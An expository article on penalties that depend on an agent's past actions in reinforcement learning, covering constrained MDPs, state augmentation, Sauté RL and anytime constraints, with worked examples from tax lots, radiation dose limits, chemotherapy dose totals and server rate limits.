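# Penalties that depend on an agent's past actions: how they are specified, learned and gamed

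## What does it mean for a penalty to depend on past actions?

A penalty for an action is history-dependent if its size can vary with what the agent did earlier, even when the action and the current state of the agent's surroundings are the same. For example, two investors who sell the same share on the same day at the same price can owe different tax because they paid different prices for it years before. A nuclear worker who received a large radiation dose last year may have to stay out of a room that a colleague can enter. A web server may answer a program's first hundred requests in a minute and refuse an identical one that follows.

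Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Most of its theory assumes that the penalty for an action depends only on the present situation, so the standard model rules out penalties that depend on past actions. An engineer who wants to base penalties on a running total has to store that total somewhere and decide what penalty the system receives for adding to it.

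### The standard model

The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, such as a robot, a program or a taxpayer. At each step it is in a *state*, which is everything the model records about its surroundings, and it takes an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a number that may be negative, and the state changes, often partly at random. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game. When a problem has no natural end, researchers usually *discount* later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

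A *Markov decision process* (MDP) puts these pieces together. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability P of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a). The word "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state s and the current action a. How the agent got there makes no difference. This assumption does a lot of work. In the discounted case every MDP has an optimal policy that is just a fixed table from states to actions, with no memory at all, and the value v(s) of being in a state obeys a simple equation:

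v(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. A program can therefore compute the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it, without using the history that led to it.

Gaon and Brafman study what happens when the assumption fails. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, two situations can look identical to the robot but call for different behavior. A learner that overlooks this may never make coffee or always make it, depending on how often people ask and how much effort it takes to make. Their other example is a reward for serving food only if the server's hands are still clean from an earlier wash. Reversing the sign of the reward in either example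 would make it a history-dependent penalty.

### Prices and limits

A penalty is a price. An agent that must pay 5 for an action will still take it if the action brings in 6. A constraint is a limit, and no amount of reward makes up for breaking it. The usual way to put limits into reinforcement learning is the *constrained MDP*, an MDP with a cost C(s, a) for each step and a bound d on the total. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, write the problem as follows:

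maximize E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E stands for the average over runs, so a single run may go over d.

Low and Kumar object to two assumptions in this formula. The first is that somebody can supply a number for the cost of every step, which is hard when people can recognize unsafe behavior but can't quantify it. The second is that the cost of each step depends only on the current state and action. If the designer left out of the state something that matters for safety, such a step-by-step cost may not exist, and one has to judge the whole sequence of states and actions. They define a sequence as safe only if every stretch within it is safe.

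Per-unit penalties and limits can also be used together. For 50 years, American facilities that use radioactive materials have had to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) and below a maximum dose. The limit rules out the highest doses, and ALARA puts some pressure on facilities to reduce any dose below it. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported in July that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had proposed dropping ALARA and keeping the limits. Doses could then rise toward the maximum, since a limit alone gives facilities no reason to stay far below it. The commission responds that the limits are already well below the levels associated with health effects.

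### The account, the update rule and the penalty function

To write down a history-dependent penalty one has to specify three things. The first is the *account*, m, the running record from which the penalty follows. It may be a total, a list of purchases or a count of recent requests. Then comes an update rule, u, which gives the new account after each action, and finally a penalty function, f, which gives the cost of the next action:

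new account: m′ = u(m, s, a)

cost of the action: c = f(m, s, a)

A penalty is history-dependent if the same action in the same state can receive a different penalty when the agent's past is different. Keeping a record of the past does not make a penalty history-dependent if the penalty would be the same for every past the agent could have had.

A simple sum of penalties charged at a fixed rate does not count as depending on past actions under this test. If a bridge has a $2 toll, a driver who has crossed 50 times has paid $100, and that total depends on the driver's history. But the next crossing still costs $2, like the first, so the driver doesn't need a record of past payments to decide whether to cross.

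Now suppose that the first ten crossings are free and each one after that costs $2. The same driver in the same car at the same hour pays nothing or $2, depending on how many crossings the driver has already made. A price that rises gradually also makes the charge depend on past crossings. If the total bill for m crossings is m² cents, the next crossing costs (m + 1)² − m² = 2m + 1 cents, which is 1 cent for the first and 101 cents for the fifty-first. If C(m) is the total bill for m units, the next x units cost C(m + x) − C(m), which depends on m unless C is a straight line.

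A hard limit L is the most extreme bend. The next x units carry no penalty while m + x ≤ L and an infinite penalty after that, so the only fact about its past that the agent needs is its *remaining budget*, L − m. Regulators can also choose something in between. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to replace ALARA with what it calls a "graded approach", in which protective measures get stricter as workers' potential doses approach the limit. As a penalty function, this is roughly a penalty per unit that starts low and rises.

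Whether a reward depends on history is relative to what the state contains. If the coffee robot's state included a marker for an unfilled order, its reward would depend on the present alone, and Gaon and Brafman note that some addition of this kind works in all but pathological cases. In general, a history-dependent reward is a function of the entire sequence of past states and actions. These sequences can grow without end, so nobody can write the function out case by case. Gaon and Brafman therefore restrict themselves to rewards that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute. An account simplifies the history in a similar way, because it treats all pasts with the same m alike. For example, a server that counts up to 100 requests needs to distinguish only 101 situations, however many request histories lead to them.

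### Tax lots

When an American investor sells shares, the taxable gain is the amount the sale brings in minus the *basis*, which is generally what the investor paid for the shares, including commissions. If the investor bought the same stock at several prices, the basis depends on which shares were sold. Suppose someone buys 100 shares at \$10 each, later buys another 100 at \$40, and then sells 100 at \$50, bringing in \$5,000. For the same sale in the same market, the gain is \$4,000 if the investor sold the oldest shares, which have a basis of \$1,000, but only \$1,000 if the investor sold the most expensive ones, which have a basis of \$4,000.

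The IRS's *Publication 550*, the US tax agency's guide to investment income, lets investors choose which shares to sell. If a broker holds the stock, the investor must specify the shares to the broker at the time of the sale and get written confirmation within a reasonable time. An investor who can't identify the shares must treat those acquired first as sold first.

The account here is a list of *lots*, each with a number of shares, a price and a date. A purchase adds a new lot. A sale removes shares from the lot the investor names, or from the oldest lot if the investor names none. The penalty is the tax rate times the gain on the shares removed.

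The unsold lot carries the rest of the gain forward. The investor who reported \$4,000 still holds the shares that cost \$40 each, and selling them at \$50 adds another \$1,000. The one who reported \$1,000 still holds the \$10 shares, which will add \$4,000 at the same price. Both end up reporting \$5,000, so the choice of lot mainly shifts gain from one year to another. For this to work, each sale has to update the record of which shares remain, or an investor could name the \$40 lot twice. *Basis of property* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a taxpayer who has sold an identified lot to take that sale into account when working out which stock is left.

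Actions that are not penalized at the time can also change the record that determines a later penalty. In an example from the IRS, an investor buys 100 shares at \$10 in 2010 and 200 more at \$11 in January 2011, gives 50 to a son that July, and buys another 100 at \$9 in 2013. In April 2025 the investor sells 130 shares but cannot identify which ones they are. The gift came out of the oldest lot, so the sale uses up the 50 remaining \$10 shares and 80 of the \$11 shares, for a basis of \$500 + \$880 = \$1,380. If the investor had kept the 50 shares, the basis would have been \$1,330, so the gift lowers the taxable gain by \$50 almost fourteen years later.

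For mutual fund shares, and for some shares from dividend reinvestment plans, the IRS also allows an average basis. If the 200 shares in the first example were fund shares, each would have a basis of \$25 and the gain would be \$2,500. Averaging replaces the separate lot prices with a total cost and a number of shares, but the record must still include the purchase dates. A gain counts as long-term only if the investor held the shares for more than a year, and for that purpose the IRS treats the oldest shares as the ones sold.

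### Dose limits

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body, recommends a limit on the radiation that people receive at work. According to its online guide, ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, the limit is 20 millisieverts a year averaged over defined periods of five years, with no single year above 50. (The sievert measures radiation dose weighted for its effect on the body, and a millisievert, mSv, is a thousandth of one.) An average of 20 over five years is a budget of 100. If E is a worker's dose so far this year and D the dose so far in the current five-year period, the most the worker may still receive this year is

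the smaller of 50 − E and 100 − D

A worker who takes 50 mSv in the first year has 50 mSv left for the next four years. If the worker takes another 50 mSv in the second year, the budget is used up and they can't take any more occupational dose for three years.

European law uses the same two numbers with a different update rule. *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (Council of the European Union, 2013) sets an ordinary limit of 20 mSv in any single year. National authorities may authorize up to 50 in special circumstances, provided that the average over *any* five consecutive years stays within 20. A worker who receives 10, 10, 10, 20 and, with authorization, 50 mSv has a five-year total of 100, which satisfies both rules. If these five years make up one of the ICRP's defined periods, the total then resets to zero and the worker may receive another 50 in the sixth year. Under the European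 rule, years two to five add up to 90, which leaves 10 for the sixth.

The figure of 20 mSv a year comes from a lifetime dose. The Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, explains that the ICRP considered several possible doses over a full working life and judged about 1 sievert to be tolerable, which is 20 mSv a year over 50 years. A five-year account can therefore protect against a lifetime risk. Ten periods of 100 mSv add up to 1 sievert, so an employer can forget the earlier periods and the worker will still stay within the lifetime figure.

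Doctors track each patient's lifetime dose of doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug of the anthracycline family, because it can damage the heart muscle. PDR's *Adriamycin PFS* gives a maximum of 550 milligrams per square meter of body surface (mg/m²). Pfizer, one of the makers, recommends 60 to 75 mg/m² every 21 days when doctors give the drug alone, so a patient who has never had it can have nine cycles at the lower dose or seven at the higher. A patient who received 300 mg/m² in an earlier course of treatment has 250 left, enough for four cycles at the lower dose. In its *doxorubicin hydrochloride* label, Pfizer tells doctors to count earlier doses of other anthracyclines and of a related group of drugs toward the total.

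The penalty for the next dose also begins to rise well before 550 mg/m². PDR advises doctors who continue treatment beyond 300 mg/m² to check the heart more often and to consider dexrazoxane, a drug that reduces heart damage. A patient at 290 and a patient at 310 might receive the same infusion on the same day, but only the second would need the extra checks.

### Rate limits

Operators of online services limit how many requests a client may send in a given time. Three rules are in common use, and they differ mostly in what information about past requests they store. Below, L is the number of requests allowed, W is the window length in seconds, and t is the time of a new request.

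The *fixed window* cuts time into blocks of W seconds. The account is a counter, n, together with the number of the current block, k:

k = ⌊t / W⌋, and n returns to 0 whenever k changes

accept if n < L, then set n to n + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. The server can forget everything that happened before the current block began.

The *sliding window* looks back exactly W seconds from each new request. The account is the list of times tᵢ at which the server accepted earlier ones:

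n(t) = the number of tᵢ with t − W < tᵢ ≤ t

accept if n(t) < L, then add t to the list

This takes more memory, up to L separate times for each client.

The *token bucket* works like an allowance. A bucket holds at most B tokens and refills at r tokens a second, and each request uses up one. If the bucket held b tokens at its last update, at time t₀, then at time t:

b becomes the smaller of B and b + r × (t − t₀)

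accept if b ≥ 1, then set b to b − 1

The record of past requests consists of only two numbers, the token count and the time of the last update. Over any period of T seconds, the server accepts at most B + r × T requests, where B is the number of tokens in a full bucket and r × T is the number added during that period.

The choice of rule can greatly change how long a client must wait after the same requests. Let L be 10 and W be 5 seconds, and let the bucket hold 10 tokens and refill at 2 a second, so that each rule allows two requests a second in the long run. A client stays silent until second 4 and then sends ten requests at once, which all three servers accept. With the fixed window, the client can send ten more after one second, when a new block starts at second 5, which is an obvious weakness. With the sliding window, it must wait five seconds, until second 9. With the token bucket,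 it can send one request after half a second and another every half second after that.

These rules are limits because the operator refuses the extra requests. The operator could instead keep the same account and charge for those requests, which would turn the limit into a price without changing the update rule.

### Harm, account and penalty

Most of these rules are meant to limit some harm, such as cancer, heart damage or an overloaded server. Tax is an exception, because the account there tracks profit. Nobody can observe the harm at the moment of decision, so somebody picks a quantity they can record and attaches the penalty to that. The recorded quantity can be a poor measure of the harm, as the drug limit shows.

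Late doses of doxorubicin seem to do far more heart damage than early ones, which is the real argument for tracking the total dose. The review *Role of mitochondria in doxorubicin-mediated cardiotoxicity* cites a retrospective study that found heart failure in 5% of patients at a total of 400 mg/m², 16% at 500, 26% at 550 and 48% at 700. The first 400 mg/m² brought 5 percentage points of risk, the next 100 brought 11, and the 50 after that brought 10. Another study in the same review put the risk at 4% below 500 mg/m² and 36% above 600. These are observations of patients whom doctors were already treating, so the exact shape of the curve probably shouldn't be relied on much. Pfizer describes the risk as "generally proportional to the cumulative exposure". If it were exactly proportional, every milligram would add the same risk, and a fixed penalty per milligram, like a toll on a bridge, would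 match the harm without any record of earlier doses.

The risk in these figures also climbs steeply both below and above 550 mg/m², with no jump at that dose. The penalty adds the sharp cutoff, so it is unsurprising that experts set it at different doses. *Variability in anthracycline dose conversions and cardiotoxicity monitoring* lists lifetime thresholds for ordinary doxorubicin that range from 400 to 550 mg/m². For a version of the drug in tiny fatty capsules, which many doctors consider easier on the heart, the European Society for Medical Oncology's guidelines allow 900 mg/m², while the manufacturers' product information allows 450.

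Doctors also disagree about the total itself. A patient may receive several anthracyclines over the years, so doctors convert each dose into an equivalent amount of doxorubicin and add them up. There is no agreed standard for the conversion factors, which can differ substantially, so two hospitals could calculate different remaining budgets for the same patient.

In other cases the designers of an account leave things out on purpose. The ICRP's dose limits exclude natural background radiation and medical exposure, although a hospital scan adds to a worker's lifetime dose just as a shift at a reactor does. ICRPaedia explains that a limit on medical exposure might make diagnosis or treatment less effective and do the patient more harm than good. Rate limits are cruder still, because a request for a stored page and a request that sets off a minute of heavy computation each add one to the count,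 unless the operator deducts more tokens for the second. To stay under such a limit, a client can bundle its work into fewer, heavier requests, which lowers the count without reducing the load on the server. This is *gaming the account*, which means lowering the recorded total without lowering the harm it is meant to measure.

Reputation is a record of past actions that other people keep, rather than the agent or the authority that sets the penalty, as in the cases so far. A lender looks at a borrower's missed payments before setting an interest rate, and buyers read a seller's old reviews before they order. Past actions can therefore lead to worse terms or lost business. The record is spread across many people, who may each remember something different and revise their judgments by rules they never wrote down.

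## Can the history be stored in the state?

A designer can turn a history-dependent penalty into an ordinary one by adding the account m, or a summary of it, to the state s. Researchers call this *state augmentation*. The coffee robot's marker for an unfilled order is one such addition. The agent then chooses its actions based on the pair (s, m). But there can be far more pairs than there were states, and the agent needs a good action for each pair.

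### From histories to states

In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) studied decision processes that are like an MDP except that the reward can depend on the whole history. They point out that people often want to reward behavior that extends over time, and that designing a state by hand that holds the right amount of history is hard. They let the designer describe the rewarded behavior in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happened when. An algorithm then builds an equivalent MDP from the description.

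*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) defines what makes the new process equivalent to the old one. Each state of the new process is an old state plus some information about the past. It offers the same actions as the old state, with the same probabilities of moving to each next state. Its reward equals the reward the old process would give for the whole history up to that point. Every history in the old process then matches exactly one path through the new one, so an optimal policy for the new process is also optimal for the old one and yields the same reward.

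Their smallest example has two states, and the agent earns a reward only the first time it reaches the second. The state alone doesn't distinguish a first visit from a later one, but one extra bit is enough to record whether the agent has been there before. The new process has four states, and only one of them carries the reward.

Another example is a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every 8 hours and is penalized if the patient takes a second one too early. One bit isn't enough to track this, but a clock that counts the hours since the last pill and stops at 8 would be. It can stop there because the penalty is the same whether the last pill was 8 hours ago or 30.

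### What a finite memory can hold

A *reward machine* is a convenient way to write down this kind of memory. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a machine that specifies the reward and has a finite number of internal states. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) describes how it runs. At each step, a labelling function identifies which events have just happened, such as "someone asked for coffee". The machine moves to a new internal state depending on those events, and its internal state determines which reward function applies. The coffee robot needs two internal states, "open order" and "no open order".

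Toro Icarte and Klassen use reward machines mainly because these let the learner see how the reward works. A robot that delivers coffee without an order earns nothing, but it can look up what the same delivery would have earned with an open order and learn from that too.

A finite machine can't summarize every history. Two histories can share an internal state only if every possible continuation would earn the same rewards after both. Finite memory is enough when all possible histories fall into a finite number of groups whose members can share a state. Computer scientists then call the reward a *regular* function of the history. A limit on a whole-number count, like the server's 100 requests, meets this condition. The toll that rises by 2 cents with every crossing does not, because each count leads to a different next price and the count can grow forever.

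The state can include a quantity with infinitely many possible values. A single counter can track the rising toll, although it has no largest value. A budget measured in arbitrary fractions can also take infinitely many values, but a program can store it as one decimal number and feed it to a neural network along with the rest of the state.

### Sauté RL: the remaining budget as a state variable

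Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do exactly this. (The name is short for "safety augmented".) The designer sets a budget d, and step t has a safety cost cₜ that is never negative. Costs may be discounted, so that step t uses up γᵗcₜ of the budget. Before step t, the agent therefore has

wₜ = d − (c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁)

left. The obvious update is wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − γᵗcₜ, but then the same cost uses up a different amount at different times, and the agent would also need to know t. Sootla and colleagues avoid this by tracking zₜ = wₜ / γᵗ instead. Substituting gives

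zₜ₊₁ = (wₜ − γᵗcₜ) / γᵗ⁺¹ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ, starting from z₀ = d

The update no longer depends on the time step. Dividing by γ expresses the remaining budget in terms of costs at the current step. Suppose that d = 10, γ = 0.9 and every step costs 1. After one step z is (10 − 1) / 0.9 = 10, and it stays at 10 at every later step. This is correct because the total discounted cost, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, is exactly 10. With γ = 1, which Sootla and colleagues use in all their experiments, z is the remaining budget.

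The next step is to get rid of the constraint. Because costs are never negative, a total that has gone over d can't come back down, so a limit on the final total is the same as the requirement that z ≥ 0 at every step. (Refunds would break this argument.) Sootla and colleagues write the task as minimizing a cost, and they reshape that cost as follows:

task cost at this step = the ordinary task cost if z ≥ 0, and +∞ if z < 0

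This leaves an ordinary MDP with states (s, z) and no constraint. Since learning algorithms can't work with infinite numbers, the practical version replaces +∞ with a large penalty n per step.

Sootla and colleagues prove three theorems about this construction. When nothing is random, the constrained problem and the reshaped one have the same optimal policies. For the random case, they assume that costs are bounded, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the transition probabilities vary continuously. For any finite n, the usual equation for the value of a state then holds, and an optimal policy needs to look only at s and z. As n grows, the optimal values converge to those of the problem with the infinite penalty. Finally, if the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy with a finite average cost, that policy stays within the budget with probability one, because any chance of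 an infinite cost would make the average infinite. It is also the best of the policies that stay within the budget with probability one.

The guarantee of never breaking the limit is therefore for the problem with an infinite n, which nobody actually solves. With a finite n, the penalty for going over budget is also finite, and a policy may accept a small enough risk of it. If there are finitely many states, actions and steps, and some policy can keep to the limit, then some finite n is large enough to rule out all the policies that break it. But that n depends on how rare the violations are, which the designer may not know. The theorems also apply only to the optimal policy and don't cover violations while the agent is still learning.

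### A two-step example

Suppose an agent has a budget of 1. Step one costs 0 or 1, each with probability ½, whatever the agent does. In step two the agent can take a reward of 10 at a cost of 1, or do nothing.

An agent that sees the account takes the reward if step one was free and declines it otherwise. It earns 5 on average and never breaks the limit. An agent that doesn't see the account can't tell whether step one was free. If it takes the reward with probability p, it earns 10p on average and breaks the limit with probability p/2. To never break the limit, it must set p = 0 and earn nothing. If it always takes the reward, it earns 10 and breaks the limit half the time.

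A bigger penalty doesn't help the second agent, which can't see the account. Let n be a one-time penalty for going over. The agent that sees the account behaves correctly for any n above 10. The second agent compares 0 with 10 − n/2, so it always takes the reward if n is below 20 and never takes it if n is above 20. No value of n gets it to 5 without violations, because it can't tell when taking the reward would put it over.

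The example also gives a value to the budget itself. Let V(z) be the most the agent can expect to earn from here on with z units left. The *shadow price* of a unit is the future reward the agent gives up by using it now:

shadow price = V(z) − V(z − 1)

After step one, V(1) = 10 and V(0) = 0, so the last unit is worth 10. Before step one, a budget of 1 is worth 5. A budget of 2 would be worth 10, because the agent would always have enough budget to get the reward, so the second unit adds 5 and a third would add nothing.

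Suppose that between the two steps somebody offers the agent a reward of 4 for an action that uses one unit of its budget. With one unit left it should refuse, since that unit will earn 10 in step two. With two units left it should accept, because it has no other use for the second one. The limit imposes no penalty for using either unit, but an agent that plans ahead should act as if there were one, whose size depends on the account and on the opportunities still to come. After step two this penalty drops to zero, and any budget left over is wasted.

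### Why the running total is enough

In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) study *anytime constraints*, which require the running total to stay within the budget B at every moment of every run. Their example is a car that must not run out of fuel between two cities. Limiting expected fuel use would not be enough, because the car could still run out on a particular trip. Refueling subtracts from the running total.

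The proof that an agent needs the cost history uses the two-step example with a general budget B and reward x. An agent that sees the first cost earns x/2 on average. A policy that ignores that cost and never exceeds the budget earns 0 however large x is, so ignoring the history can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward.

This result also holds without randomness. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that can go left, which brings a reward and one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. If the agent is allowed at most Δ units of damage, the best plan is to go left Δ times and then right. A policy without memory can't keep track of how many times it has gone left. If it goes left with any probability p above zero, it exceeds the limit with probability p to the power Δ + 1. With Δ = 3 and p = ½, that is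 one run in 16. The only safe policy without memory goes right immediately and earns the least.

The agent doesn't need the full list of past costs, though. If two histories have led to the same state at the same time with the same total, the same future actions will keep the total within B and earn the same rewards, so there is no reason to act differently. McMahan and Zhu turn this into an algorithm. It starts from the initial state with a total of 0 and works forward. At each pair of state and total, it allows only the actions that are certain to keep the total within B, and it adds the pairs they lead to. The result is an MDP without constraints, which any standard method can solve. The algorithm removes actions that could cause violations instead of penalizing violations as Sauté RL does, so there is no n to choose.

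An action that keeps the agent within the limit now can still lead to a dead end, a state from which the agent can't be sure of staying within it. McMahan and Zhu's method gives dead ends a value of minus infinity, so planning avoids them. Castellano and colleagues define the *minimal budget* of each state and action as the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can still be sure of staying within the limit. They calculate a total for every next state the action could lead to, which is the smallest minimal budget among the actions available there, plus 1 if the move there can cause damage. The largest of these totals is the action's minimal budget, and the action is safe if the agent has at least that much budget left. Probabilities matter only in whether they are zero, because the limit must hold in every possible run, however unlikely.

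### How hard is it to plan with a budget?

An agent that knows the total knows how much of its budget is left, but choosing how to use it can be very hard. The *knapsack problem* is to pick the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. McMahan and Zhu show that this is a special case of planning under an anytime constraint. At step i, the agent takes or leaves item i. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the weight limit is the budget. The surroundings never change, and nothing is random. Finding the best policy is therefore *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for thousands of other difficult problems.

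With two budgets, even finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard. Suppose the agent must place each number in a list on the left or the right, and each side may hold at most half of the total. It can succeed only if the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether they can is a well-known NP-hard problem. Settling for a rough approximation of the best reward doesn't make the problem easier, because the agent still needs a policy that stays within both budgets.

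The difficulty comes from the number of possible totals. Thirty take-or-leave decisions with arbitrary costs can produce over a billion (2³⁰) different totals, but at most 301 if the costs are whole numbers from 0 to 10. McMahan and Zhu's algorithm needs time and memory proportional to the number of totals, so it is fast if costs have few digits. More precisely, for a fixed number of budgets, it runs in polynomial time if the number of bits in each cost grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem size.

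When costs have many digits, one can round them. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of some small amount ℓ. Over H steps the recorded total is then at most Hℓ too low, so the agent may overspend by that much, but it earns at least as much as the best policy that keeps strictly to the budget. In their tests, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the rounded one took 2 seconds for 100 steps with a permitted overrun of 10%. (The budgets in these speed tests were too large ever to bind, which makes the number of totals as large as possible.)

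A designer who can't accept any overrun can lower the budget by the possible error before planning. This is safe, but even a slightly smaller budget can greatly reduce the best achievable reward. If earning the only reward uses the entire budget, an agent with a slightly smaller budget earns nothing. In McMahan and Zhu's tests with budgets of 0.1 and 10, the cautious version earned nearly as much as the one that could overspend, even in the worst of ten trials. These tests used randomly generated knapsack problems, and the cautious version could do much worse on a problem built around one large item.

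### How much memory does each account need?

The accounts from the previous section differ a lot in how much they have to store:

| Account | What it stores | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Token bucket | number of tokens | fixed |
| Fixed window | number of requests, position in the block | fixed |
| ICRP dose limit | dose this year, dose this period, year of the period | fixed |
| European dose limit | dose in each of the last five years | fixed |
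| Sliding window | time of each recent request | up to L times |
| Tax lots | shares, price and date of each lot | grows with purchases |

The token bucket doesn't need to store the time of its last update if it refills at every tick of a clock the agent can see.

For planning, the number of different values that the account can take matters more than the number of entries. If requests arrive only on whole seconds, the account for the earlier bucket of ten tokens, refilling at 2 a second, can take 11 values. With the earlier limit of ten requests in 5 seconds, a fixed window has 55 possible values (11 counts times 5 positions in the block). A sliding window has 3,003, because its account must distinguish every way of spreading up to ten requests over the last 5 seconds. All three rules allow the same long-run rate, so an engineer who wants an agent to plan around a rate limit has a good reason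 to choose the token bucket.

Tax lots can require far more states. An investor who buys one share a month for ten years has 120 lots. If the investor may sell them in any order, there are 2¹²⁰ possible sets of remaining shares, more than 10³⁶. No program could list them all, so a planner has to rely on a summary or a rule of thumb, such as selling the lot with the highest purchase price first. If the investor instead follows the IRS's default rule, under which the oldest shares are sold first, the number of shares sold determines which ones are left, and that number has only 121 possible values.

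### What no reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task that a designer might try to communicate through a reward that depends only on the present: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no such reward can express.

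One of their examples has two states with two actions each, which makes four policies. The designer accepts every policy except the one that chooses action 2 in both states. Suppose a reward makes all three accepted policies optimal. In each state, one of the accepted policies chooses action 2, so action 2 must be an optimal choice in both states. But a policy that makes an optimal choice in every state is optimal, so the forbidden policy is optimal too.

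If the agent passes through each state once, this task is just a limit on action 2, which the agent may use at most once. State augmentation solves it. With a counter in the state, the designer can set a penalty of 0 for the first use of action 2 and 1 for the second, and the three accepted policies tie for first place. Without the counter, the designer could set a small penalty for every use. As Abel and colleagues note, that ranks the forbidden policy last, but it also makes the agent avoid the first use, which was supposed to carry no penalty.

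So their result holds for a fixed set of states, and adding an account can remove the obstacle. Abel and colleagues left rewards based on history aside, partly because the number of possible histories explodes with their length. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how far such rewards can go. If a designer's preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, then some function u assigns every history h a number that reflects them. The reward for a step is then the change it makes to that number:

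reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Storing the history in the state generally requires complete memory of the past. An account is useful when a small summary of the history h is enough to calculate the difference.

Hard limits don't quite fit one of these axioms, continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a large reward within the limit, B a small one, and C a violation. Someone who insists that the limit hold with probability one will reject any gamble with a chance of C, however small, so no gamble matches B. This is why a finite penalty can generally only approximate such a limit, and why Sauté RL needs n to go to infinity.

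Augmentation also can't help when the designer cares about something that no single history contains. Two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches produce the same histories, so every reward based on history scores them equally. No single history contains an average over runs either. In the two-step example, a designer might want the agent that can't see the account to take the reward with probability p = ½, which would bring its average cost to 1. But the agent's expected reward is linear in p, so the best p is 0 or 1 unless every p is equally good. No reward can therefore make ½ the only best choice.

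## Must the limit hold on average, in every run or at every moment?

Most research on constrained reinforcement learning limits the average cost over many runs, so individual runs can far exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 10, and an agent's cost is zero in nine runs out of ten and 100 in the tenth. The average is 10, so the agent meets the limit. If each run were one worker's year at a nuclear plant and the cost were a dose in millisieverts, one worker in ten would receive twice the ICRP's maximum for a single year.

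### Five ways to write the limit

Let C be the total cost of a run, cₜ the cost of step t, and d the limit. E stands for an average over runs and P for a probability.

| Limit | Formula | The agent above, with d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | meets it |
| Chance | P(C > d) ≤ δ | meets it if δ is at least 10% |
| Tail risk | CVaR(C) ≤ d | breaks it |
| Almost sure | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | breaks it |
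| Anytime | P(c₁ + … + cₜ ≤ d at every t) = 1 | breaks it |

A chance constraint counts the runs that go over the limit and ignores how far over they go, so a cost of 100 and a cost of a million are equally bad. The tail-risk limit takes size into account. CVaR, or *conditional value at risk*, is the average cost of the worst runs, where the designer chooses the fraction α of runs that count as the worst:

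CVaR(C) = min over x of [ x + E[max(C − x, 0)] / α ]

With α = 20%, half of the agent's worst fifth of runs have a cost of 100 and half have a cost of zero, so CVaR is 50. With α = 10%, CVaR is 100. With α = 100%, it is the average over all runs. By lowering α, a designer can therefore move gradually from a limit on the average toward a limit on every run.

The last two limits differ only if costs can be negative, as when the car in the earlier example refuels. If a car with a 10-liter tank burns 15 liters and then takes on 10, its net use of 5 liters satisfies an almost-sure limit of 10, but it would have run out of fuel before refueling.

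An average limit gives some protection against very bad runs. If costs are never negative and average at most 10, at most one run in ten can cost 100 or more, and at most one in a hundred can cost 1,000 or more. The agent above has runs of that last size as often as the average limit allows. A designer can also turn a chance constraint into an average limit by assigning a new cost of 1 to any run whose total goes over d and 0 to all others. The average of this new cost is the probability of going over d. But the new cost depends on the running total, so the agent again needs that total in its state.

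### The case for average limits

An agent under an ordinary average limit doesn't need to see the account. In the earlier two-step example (a random cost of 0 or 1, then a reward of 10 at a cost of 1), an agent that can't see the account meets an average limit of 1 by taking the reward half the time. It earns 5 on average, as much as the agent that sees the account, but its total cost exceeds 1 in a quarter of its runs, while the other agent's never does.

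This holds more generally. For any policy with a memory, one can write down how often it takes each action in each state at each step. A policy without memory that picks actions at random with the same frequencies has the same average reward and the same average cost. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, therefore look for the best policy among those that see only the current state and the step number. Let q(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at a given step and takes action a. The problem becomes

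maximize Σ q(s, a) × R(s, a) subject to Σ q(s, a) × C(s, a) ≤ d

where the sums also run over the steps, and q must be consistent with the transition probabilities. Everything here is linear in q, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the best policy quickly.

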